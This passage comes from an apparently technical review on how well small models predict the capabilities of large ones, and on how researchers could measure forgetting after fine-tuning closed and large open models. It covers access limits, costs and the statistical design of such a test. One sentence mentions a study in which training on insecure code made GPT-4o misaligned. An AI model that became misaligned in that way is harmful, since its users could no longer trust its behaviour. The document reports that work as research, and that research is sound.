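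*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much predictability each scoring step removes. For about 90% of the questions in a difficult science set, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

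OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores on the HumanEval programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups and too high for the easiest one. The method requires every model to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't forecast an ability that small models lack. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell with size among the smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

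Such irregular trends are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a previous study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on small details. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. One difference between the experiments was the number of answer options.

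Sudden jumps in task scores are the hardest results to predict from small models. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scores on some tasks begin to improve only after the pretraining loss falls below a certain level. Models with a higher loss perform at about chance, so differences in their accuracy are mostly random.

A more sensitive measure can sometimes find a signal in models that can't yet do a task. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, wanted to use a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the reasoning scores of much larger ones. Its own accuracy on competition mathematics was useless for this, because it drifted downward with more training while that of larger models rose. They replaced accuracy with a measure they call rBridge:

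1. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem.
2. The researchers measure how probable the small model finds each token of that reasoning.
3. They give more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about, so that a step in the argument counts for more than formatting.

Averaged over six benchmarks, this measure explained 83% of the variation in a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy, compared with 31% for the small model's own accuracy. Part of that fit is to be expected, because each data point pairs the two models after the same amount of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and two quantities that both improve during training tend to correlate. The curve also can't be fitted until the large model has been trained.

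Koh and colleagues ran a harder test with a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve on one training dataset and used it to predict scores after training on another. The error was at most 1.4 points on four of the five benchmarks, but the prediction for the fifth, CommonsenseQA, was 9.7 points too high.

### Choosing between training datasets

A developer choosing training data needs to know which option is better, not the exact score of each. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. The pattern held on two multiple-choice tests even though the small models did no better than guessing on them.

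The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask for specific facts or passages, especially for the smallest models. It also varied between questions. The losses of small and large models moved together on the great majority of HellaSwag questions, but less consistently on SQuAD. A small model can therefore predict a dataset's average effect well without predicting which answers will change, and item-by-item counts of forgetting depend on which answers change.

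In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three runs of each combination, although they stopped many of the repeat runs early. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the larger models. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend through several sizes did no better for the same compute.

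Here too, probabilities often worked better than accuracy. On two sets of programming problems that were too hard for the small models, rankings based on accuracy were right only about half the time, while rankings based on the probability of the correct answer were right about 80% of the time. Using probabilities didn't help on two mathematics tests, so a more sensitive measure may not reveal every ability that accuracy misses.

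### Why a very low learning rate helps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that such experiments use the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a developer tunes the settings to the dataset it has chosen. (This is not the Wang group that analysed how models acquire facts.) They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web dataset and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. The original dataset produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less repeated text did so at a slightly higher rate.

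They then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the results with those of a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. When they lowered the small models' learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth of the usual value, the correlation rose above 0.92.

A single training step shows why the rate matters. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on a test text by approximately

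−η·g + ½·η²·c

g measures how well the direction that suits the training data also suits the test text, and c measures how sharply the test loss curves upward along that direction. Suppose dataset A has g = 3 and c = 20, and dataset B has g = 1 and c = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.029 and B by about 0.010. At 0.3, the ranking flips because A's two terms cancel, leaving the loss unchanged, while B lowers it by 0.12. If each dataset gets its own best learning rate, A again lowers the loss more, by 0.225 compared with 0.125 for B.

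With a larger c for dataset A, B would have won after tuning, even though A would still have looked better at a tiny rate. So the one-step calculation explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't guarantee that a tiny rate gives the right ranking. To support using a tiny rate, Wang and colleagues rely on their experiments and on a proof for a much simpler kind of network. The proof shows that such a network, if it is wide enough and trained at a low enough rate, will very probably rank two datasets as an infinitely wide one would. Their largest models had 1 billion parameters, so the method is untested at the sizes where developers would most want to use it.

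The table compares the main predictions.

| Study | Small models | Large model | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At most 1/10,000 of the compute | GPT-4 | Final loss | Accurate, but no published error |
| Koh and colleagues | 1 billion | 32 billion | Reasoning scores during training | 83% of variation explained |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million | 1 billion | Better of two datasets | About 80% of pairs correct |
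| Wang and colleagues | 70 to 125 million | Up to 1 billion | Ranking of datasets after tuning | Correlation below 0.75, or above 0.92 at low rates |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 57 million | 760 million | Effect of the dataset on loss | High correlation on most tests |

The detailed experiments on training data all use models with at most about a billion parameters. Only the GPT-4 prediction concerns a frontier model, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training compute. Pretraining research has a better record than forgetting research, but most of its public evidence also comes from small models.

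### What forgetting research can borrow

In pretraining experiments, every model starts from random weights, and researchers can use the same recipe at every size. Magnusson and colleagues, for example, used 100 training tokens per parameter for every model. Most forgetting experiments start from released models with different training histories, and researchers have not agreed on a law of forgetting that holds across these models. Bethune and colleagues avoided much of this problem by pretraining their own models, which is why their formula comes closest to an ordinary scaling law.

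Forgetting is also the difference between a model's scores before and after further training, which is harder to predict than either score alone. Koh and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores with an average error of about 1.4 points after pretraining and, on a smaller set of benchmarks, 1.3 points after SFT. Subtracting one prediction from the other to estimate forgetting would give an error of about 1.9 points if the two errors were independent. That is larger than many gaps between well-tuned training methods, such as the 0.8 points between gentle SFT and self-distillation in Joshi and colleagues' tool-use experiment. Predicting the change directly could work better, because errors that affect both scores would cancel.

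Loss is a weaker guide to ability after fine-tuning than after pretraining. Lourie and colleagues base their 2026 method on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same, and they warn that changing the data breaks this link. Fine-tuning changes the data. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's abilities a great deal, but Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A good forecast of a fine-tuned model's loss on old text would therefore not show which abilities it had kept.

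Forgetting researchers should not copy the very low learning rate. A well-pretrained model is near a low point of the loss on its old text, so in the formula for a single step, g is close to zero for that text and most of the damage comes from the curvature term. A very low rate makes that term negligible, which helps when ranking pretraining data but would remove most of the forgetting that researchers want to measure. The more general advice to tune each option separately still applies to forgetting research, as the dispute over SFT and on-policy training showed.

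Measuring the probability of correct answers could also help, since it might reveal damage in a small model whose accuracy is too close to chance to fall. But if the model can't solve a type of problem, a drop in that probability may show only that it has become less familiar with the wording. A large model could also lose an ability abruptly. If some abilities appear only below a certain loss, a modest rise in loss might remove them, and tests on a small model that never reached that loss would not reveal the risk. The evidence for such thresholds comes from pretraining, so it is uncertain whether abilities also disappear when loss rises back above them.

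Rankings are the most promising kind of prediction to borrow, particularly for replay, because choosing a share of old data resembles choosing a pretraining mixture. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) found that laws fitted to small models trained on different mixtures also predicted the loss of larger ones. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT's replay weight on one model and it worked on another 135 times the size, which suggests that something similar can hold for forgetting. But if the success rate in *DataDecide* carries over, a small model would still pick the wrong option in about one comparison in five, even when the large model has only seven times as many parameters.

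## What outsiders can do with closed models and with large open ones

Small models can't show on their own how much a frontier model forgets, so someone has to train very large models and measure their forgetting. Researchers outside the big companies can train a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, or they can train a large open-weight model instead. Closed models are becoming harder to train, and OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs from its last self-serve customers in January 2027. Large open models have become much easier to train, and a fine-tuning run on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can now cost less than $1,000, though only with LoRA.

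### What an experiment needs

To measure forgetting, researchers must at least be able to test a model, train it, and test the trained version on the same questions. Control over the training settings is almost as important, because a lower learning rate can remove most of the forgetting in an SFT experiment.

To compute the loss on old text, researchers need the probability the model gives to each token of text they supply, so a service that reports probabilities only for the model's own replies isn't enough. To compare the model's internal representations before and after training, they need to run the weights themselves. A copy of the model that never changes lets other teams repeat the experiment and lets the original team apply better measures later. Researchers also need the parameter count and the amount of pretraining text to place the model on a trend, and the pretraining text itself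 is the best material for replay.

| Part of the experiment | Closed model, prompts only | Closed model with a tuning service | Open model on a hosted service | Open model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | No | Yes, by the developer's method | Yes, often only with LoRA | Yes |
| Choice of settings | No | A few | Most | All |
| Token probabilities | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
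| Access to weights | No | No | Yes, by download | Yes |
| Permanent copy | No | No | Yes, by download | Yes |
| Known size | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Known pretraining data | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |

### Closed models that outsiders can still train

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can't start |
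| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their mini versions and all fine-tuned copies |

A researcher who trains GPT-4o on the last possible day will have about a week to test it. OpenAI announced the shutdown three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Private arrangements may continue, because the timeline covers only self-serve access and OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. But most researchers will soon be unable to repeat experiments like the one in which training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned.

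Google still lets customers tune recent Gemini models. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for which customers supply prompts and a way to score the answers. Google also offers supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the code examples in its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* use Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains how to start a new job from a tuned model or one of its saved checkpoints. A researcher could therefore train a Gemini model on one task, then another, and measure how its performance on the first changed.

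Google Cloud accepts training files of up to 1 gigabyte for Gemini 2.5 Flash, enough for roughly 250 million tokens of English. That is well above the amount Bethune and colleagues used to fit their forgetting formula, which was at most 30 million tokens of new text.

Outsiders can fine-tune almost none of Anthropic's models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which has a March 2024 date in its identifier. When Amazon made this service generally available, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model and Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

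Outsiders can therefore train mainly older or lighter closed models. Even if a service lets them train a stronger model, it may not let them train that model's successor. Google offered supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for any Gemini 3 model when a customer posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on its developer forum. The customer was running tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and planned to move to Gemini 3 before the older model shut down.

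### How the restrictions weaken an experiment

Google's SFT customers can set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter (the small set of added parameters the service trains) and a multiplier on a recommended learning rate. For Amazon's own Nova models, customers can set one to five passes, a learning rate multiplier and the number of warm-up steps over which the rate rises (AWS News, *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, 2026). Neither company's description includes the number of examples per step.

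That omission matters because the aggressive and gentle SFT configurations that Joshi and colleagues compared on tool use differed fivefold in learning rate and fourfold in examples per step. A Gemini customer could copy only the difference in learning rate, and wouldn't know which configuration a multiplier of 1 resembled. The same multiplier could also mean different rates for two models. Researchers can reduce the problem by trying several multipliers and comparing whole trade-off curves, as *RL's Razor* did, but they still couldn't tell which setting caused a difference.

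A researcher who compares SFT with reinforcement learning on Gemini could also mistake the effect of reasoning for better retention. According to Google Cloud, a Gemini model that undergoes SFT learns to answer without its usual thinking process, and the company suggests turning thinking off or to its lowest level for tuned tasks. Reinforcement learning runs at either a minimal or a high level of thinking, and at the high level the researcher would be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't. The same mistake is possible in a simple before-and-after test if the original model thinks and the tuned one does not.

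Providers' screening of training data could distort tests of safety behaviour in particular. To test whether replay keeps a model refusing dangerous requests, researchers would upload such requests together with refusals. If the provider rejected those examples, the experiment couldn't go ahead. If it removed them without notice, the model would get less training than the researchers thought, and replay would appear not to work.

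Undisclosed parameter counts also make it hard to tell how forgetting varies with model size. Suppose the same training lowers a closed model's score by 2 points and an open 8-billion-parameter model's score by 8. The result is useful to the closed model's customers, but it doesn't show how size affects forgetting, because the closed model could have 30 billion parameters or 3 trillion. Researchers can at least rank a developer's large and "mini" models by size, without knowing how much they differ. Claude 3 Haiku is a poor test case because its size is also undisclosed and Anthropic never offered it as its largest model, so a result on Haiku might belong with the small models.

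When a model is retired, errors in earlier tests of it become permanent, because nobody can add a missing control or check whether a wrong answer came from the format. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* could correct a misleading conclusion about prime numbers because both versions of GPT-4 were still available to test. Researchers can save every answer before a shutdown, which lets other people rescore the old test but not ask new questions.

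An access programme for researchers could solve several of these problems if it let them train the model, disclosed the learning rate and parameter count, and preserved the model. Letting researchers send more prompts, even with fewer safety filters, would not solve any of these problems.

### The memory needed to train a large open model

Researchers who use open-weight models avoid most of these restrictions but need a lot of hardware. Training every weight with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter in a common set-up:

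- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how a small change in the weight would affect the loss
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages, of the gradient and of its square, which Adam uses to choose the size of each step

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion needs 16 terabytes. Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results for each batch of text, which take up more space as the texts get longer.

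LoRA needs far less memory because the original weights stay fixed. These weights take about 2 bytes each because they need no gradients, higher-precision copies or running averages. The added matrices still need 16 bytes per parameter, but they have few parameters. The table gives the memory needed, excluding activations, and the number of 80-gigabyte processors required to hold it. The LoRA column covers only the fixed weights.

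| Model | Training every weight | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 128 GB (2 processors) | 16 GB (1) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6.4 TB (80) | 0.8 TB (10) |
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 TB (200) | 2 TB (25) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8 TB (560) | 5.6 TB (70) |

The mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation per token but not these amounts of memory, because all the experts have to be loaded. Developers can also compress fixed weights further. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download is about half a byte per parameter, so training every weight would take almost 29 times as much memory as the file.

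### Hosted training

Several companies rent out training on large open models. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, gives researchers much more control than the closed-model services do. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that the customer writes a program that calls four functions, which generate text from the model, compute the gradients for a batch of examples, update the weights, and save the training state. The company runs the processors.

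Researchers using Thinking Machines Lab's service can choose the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the share of replayed data, and can stop at any point to test old abilities. The lab's *LoRA Primer* and other documentation describe custom loss functions and token probabilities for supplied text, which let them measure loss on old material. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar arrangement for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models.

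Prices depend mainly on the number of active parameters. The table shows the cost of training on 30 million tokens, the most that Bethune and colleagues used, at the rates in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*.

| Model on Tinker | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price per million training tokens | Cost for 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.40 | $12 |
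| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | $0.74 | $22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $6.60 | $198 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | $1.73 | $52 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $960 |

With that much text, the four-run tuning procedure that Joshi and colleagues recommend would cost about $3,800 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a full search of 21 settings about $20,000. Testing and reinforcement learning would add to this, because the model has to write answers at $25 per million tokens. A well-funded university group could still afford it. Several researchers gave cost as the reason they stopped at small models, but that reason is now much weaker for LoRA experiments.

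The list of models on Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* service changes quickly. The company announced Kimi K2 Thinking, the service's first trillion-parameter model, in December 2025 and retired it on 12 June 2026, along with the Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. These retirements do less harm than those of closed models because anyone can still download the weights. But a team that depended on Tinker for a trillion-parameter model would need dozens of processors to continue its work elsewhere.

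The loss of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also limits the questions researchers can ask. A base model has had only pretraining, so researchers can use it to study what instruction tuning damages. The largest base model left on Tinker has 35 billion parameters, and all the larger models there have already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. SFT on examples without reasoning can harm such models in ways that wouldn't appear in an ordinary small model, as Shenfeld and colleagues found when they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers.

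### What LoRA might change

Experiments on Tinker measure forgetting under LoRA, and the small-model evidence conflicts on whether LoRA causes more or less forgetting than training every weight. This seriously limits what the experiments can show about forgetting when developers train their own frontier models. It matters less for a hospital or law firm that tunes a closed model, because Google also uses adapters for such tuning. For those customers, LoRA on a large open model may be closer to the tuning they get than full training would be.

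LoRA also involves more choices in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested some of these choices on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained each model on mathematics and, separately, on sorting requests by intent, then measured general ability with MMLU-Pro and IFEval. The table shows averages for three placements of a similar number of added parameters. Attention is the part of the network that passes information between tokens.

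| Where the added parameters go | Accuracy on new tasks | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61.7% | −10.4 points | −7.9 points |
| Experts only | 68.6% | −3.3 points | −3.6 points |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | −1.8 points | −1.0 points |

Training only the attention layers was worse on every measure. The experts-only models in the table had one shared branch added to each layer. When Li and colleagues instead added rank-1 matrices to each expert's own weights, accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same, at 68.5%, while MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 points and IFEval fell by only 1.4.

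A more elaborate method, which gave the largest difference, lowered Qwen3's IFEval score from about 34% to 18% after training on intent. When Li and colleagues moved the method's added matrices from a separate branch into the experts' own weights, the score was 36%, and accuracy on the new task was only 2.2 points lower. Some of the original loss probably came from unfinished answers, because this change cut the share of answers that exceeded the length limit from 49% to 11%.

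Mixture-of-experts models also have settings that dense models lack, so experiments on small dense models can't reveal the risks those settings create. For example, developers often add a penalty during training to make the router spread tokens more evenly among the experts. At the strongest penalty Li and colleagues tried, IFEval scores fell by 8.5 points, and average accuracy on the new tasks was 58.6%, compared with 68.5% without the penalty.

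Li and colleagues chose each learning rate by new-task accuracy alone, so gentler settings might have reduced the losses. Their models have at most about 30 billion parameters and use only about 4 billion per token. Their main comparison also doesn't include training every weight, so it can't show whether LoRA increases or reduces forgetting in these models. But it does show that "LoRA at the same rank" is too vague a description for comparing a small dense model with a large mixture-of-experts one.

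### How well large open models can represent closed ones

Large open models close most of the size gap between small open models and frontier models, and much of the ability gap. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a test in which models optimised kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI processors. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved an average of 60.5 of the 69 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63 for GPT-6 Astra, which are both closed. Researchers can therefore use large open models to study whether fine-tuning damages advanced skills that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks.

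The original Inkling could help show whether total or active parameters are the better guide to a model's spare capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced the model on 15 July with full weights, and said it was not the strongest available. The company reports pretraining it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, which is about 46 tokens per parameter, or 1,100 per active parameter. Llama-3-8B had about 1,900 per parameter. By total parameters, Inkling should have far more spare capacity than a typical small model, but by active parameters the two are fairly close. If Inkling forgot much less than Llama under comparable training, total parameters would look like the better guide, though the two models differ in many other ways.

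Pairs of models from one developer allow a cleaner comparison. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the smaller model performs about as well as Inkling, and the company trained it with a similar recipe. With similar starting scores, it would matter much less whether forgetting is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting score. Inkling has about 3.5 times as many total parameters as Inkling-Small and about 3.4 times as many active ones. The larger GPT-OSS model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller one but only 1.4 times as many active ones. If total parameters reduce forgetting, the larger GPT-OSS model should forget noticeably less, and if active parameters do, the two should forget similar amounts.

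Neither pair includes a small dense model like those in most of the literature. The Qwen3.5 family does, and Tinker offers its dense models of 4 and 9 billion parameters and its mixture-of-experts model of 397 billion. The largest has about a hundred times as many total parameters as the smallest, but it also has a different architecture, so a difference in forgetting could come from size or architecture.

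Architecture also varies among large models. Raschka points out that Inkling has short convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring tokens, in every block. It also learns how to account for the distance between tokens instead of using RoPE, the standard method. Closed models may also have unusual features, which their developers rarely disclose. An effect that depended on such a feature could appear in one large model but not in another of the same size.

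Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab's description of its data sources, which lists public internet content, public data repositories and third-party datasets. That is too vague for anyone to reconstruct the training mixture. Researchers who want to test replay on Inkling therefore have to use similar public text or text the model generates, and neither tests what the developer could achieve with the original data.

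Large open models are also not fully independent of one another. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. If Inkling and a Kimi model lost the same ability after fine-tuning, they might share a weakness that came from this data.

Training after pretraining is probably the most important remaining difference between large open models and closed ones. A single round of instruction tuning greatly changed how much LLaMA-7B later forgot, and a closed frontier model has gone through many undisclosed stages of such training, which no open model can reproduce. Researchers can, however, repeat an experiment on large models from several developers with different training histories. If the models all forget in a similar way, a closed model of similar ability probably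 does too. If the results differ, their spread gives a rough idea of how wrong a forecast for the closed model could be.

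## How to design a test

A university group can now test directly whether a finding about forgetting in small models holds above 100 billion parameters, because hosted services will train open models of that size. A good example is the disputed claim that SFT causes more forgetting than on-policy training when both improve the model equally on the new task. The new task could be chemistry questions, which *RL's Razor* and Joshi and colleagues both used. The on-policy method could be reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers.

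The group would compare the two methods on several small models, then publish a forecast for the large models before training them. If it trained them first, it could choose whichever curve fit the results.

### Stating the claim

The group has to say which kind of transfer it is testing. Here the main claim is about the ranking of two methods, and a single number expresses it:

gap = points of earlier ability lost with SFT − points lost with reinforcement learning

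The ranking transfers if the gap is positive in both the small and the large models. The group can use the same data to test a forecast of the gap's size.

Before seeing the results, the group must also decide how large a gap would matter, because with a margin chosen afterward it could call almost any result a success. If reinforcement learning prevented a loss of only 0.2 points, few teams would go to the extra trouble, so a margin of 1 point might be reasonable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none came with a margin set in advance.

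### Choosing the models

The small models should come from one family that also has a member above 100 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 nearly fits, but its dense models of 4 and 9 billion parameters are too close in size to reveal a trend, so the group would also need a much smaller model. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones. When they compared two designs, they fitted trends to two sizes and checked them on a third. The group could likewise fit its trend to the two smallest models and check it on the 9-billion-parameter one.

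Very small models usually have the most tokens per parameter, so an apparent effect of size could come from crowding. The group should record this ratio for every model and check how much the forecast changes without the smallest model. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), larger models are typically more useful for fitting a trend, though training more small models can compensate by reducing random variation.

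A forecast also becomes less reliable as the gap in training compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict the pass rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful only when they drew on models within a factor of about 100 of its training compute. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters takes 77 times the compute of training one with 13 billion if both use the same text, and about 5,900 times if the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters. The factor of 100 was found for pretraining and may be different for forgetting.

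The group should train at least two large models from different developers, such as Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.1 Pro, since a result from one model could reflect a quirk of its architecture. If the hosted service offers only LoRA for these models, the group should train the small models with LoRA too, and the conclusion will apply only to LoRA training.

Before choosing chemistry, the group should test the large models on it before training them. If they already answer nearly every question correctly, training can improve them very little, and the group needs a harder task. Joshi and colleagues avoided tasks that models could already do well, because a model that learns little can appear to retain everything.

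### Tuning each model and matching the gains

At every size, the group tries several learning rates and numbers of examples per step, and judges each run by both gain and retention. Both methods should get the same number of trials. Small models may need more trials than large ones, as they did in pretraining. Errors at the smallest and largest fitted sizes distort an extrapolation more than errors in the middle, so the group should tune most carefully at those sizes.

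The group should choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise it will favour runs that did well on the first set by chance.

Even well-tuned runs rarely end with the same chemistry score. To compare the methods at equal gain, the group can save copies of each model during training and plot each copy's loss of earlier ability against its gain in chemistry. Suppose one SFT copy has gained 18 points in chemistry and lost 2 points of earlier ability, a later one has gained 24 and lost 5, and a reinforcement learning copy has gained 20 and lost 2. A straight line between the two SFT copies gives a loss of 3 points at a gain of 20, which is 1 point more than the reinforcement learning copy lost.

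At each model size, the group could compare the methods at 80% of the largest gain that both methods reach. A fixed gain won't work across sizes, because gaining 20 points is feasible for a model that starts at 40% but impossible for one that starts at 85%.

### Measuring the earlier abilities

The tests should cover varied abilities and include many questions that need written answers, where Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting. The group should settle the scoring rule beforehand, keep every answer, and count changes item by item, correcting for guessing. When Singh changed only the software that extracts the final answer from a model's text, one model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

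An average over all abilities can miss a real change. When Kaplan first tested fine-tuned models on seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not move. But testing many abilities separately produces false alarms. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard correction called Holm's procedure. It sorts the nine results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first result that fails.

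Kaplan also recommends checking the tests in two ways. The first is a null test on an unchanged model. The second is a "known dose", a deliberate change of known strength that shows how small a change the tests can detect. For forgetting, a dose could be an SFT run at a learning rate high enough to cause obvious damage in small models. If the tests detect no damage after a large model gets the same training, either the model is very robust or the tests are too insensitive to support claims about gentler training.

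### Why "no significant difference" does not show transfer

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against this. A small study will often find none even when there is a difference. Suppose the group gives both versions of a large model the same 300 old questions. On 10% of them, only one version is correct, and the SFT version scores 2 points lower overall. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 1.8 points, so the difference isn't significant. But the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1 to 5 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a very large one.

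A test with too few questions can make a result seem to transfer, because it may find no significant difference in forgetting between a small and a large model even if they differ.

Equivalence testing instead assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller. With a margin of 1 point, this takes two tests, one to rule out a gap of 1 or more and one to rule out a gap of −1 or less. Both pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1. The table shows how the group could interpret the gap in a large model.

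| 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 1 | SFT forgets more, by enough to matter, so the ranking transfers |
| Entirely between −1 and 1 | The methods are practically equal, so the finding does not transfer in any useful sense |
| Entirely below −1 | The ranking is reversed |
| Includes 1 or −1 | The test can't settle whether the gap matters |

An interval from 0.3 to 1.8 would fall in the last row even though it shows that SFT forgets more. With enough questions, a gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, a gap of 0.3 points measured on 100,000 questions would have an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

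To test a forecast of the gap's size, the group would apply the same method to the difference between the observed gap and the forecast.

The group can also report the smallest equivalence margin its data would support, which is the size of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a different kind of measurement. A gap of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.5 gives a margin of about 1.2 points. A reader could then treat the methods as equal only if gaps of up to 1.2 points don't matter to them.

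### How many questions and training runs

The number of questions depends on how many answers change, in either direction. Each question counts as −1 if the answer went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. If a share c of the answers change and the gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the net change over n questions is about

√(c / n)

If 10% of answers change, this is one point with 1,000 questions. That share is realistic for small changes to a model. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that a median of 12% of answers changed, while accuracy moved by a median of 2.2 points. Fine-tuning may change more answers than compression does, so the group should measure the share in a small pilot.

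To show that one model's change lies within a margin m of zero, the group needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · c / m²

The first number sets the 5% error level. The second gives the test an 80% chance of passing if the true change is zero. For c = 0.1 and m = 0.01, n is about 8,600. (Singh's published tables use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives about 6,200. With that many questions, a model that hadn't changed on average would pass only about 60% of the time, because it has to pass on both sides.)

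| Margin | Questions for one model's change | Questions to compare the changes in two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 points | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| 3 points | 950 | 1,900 |

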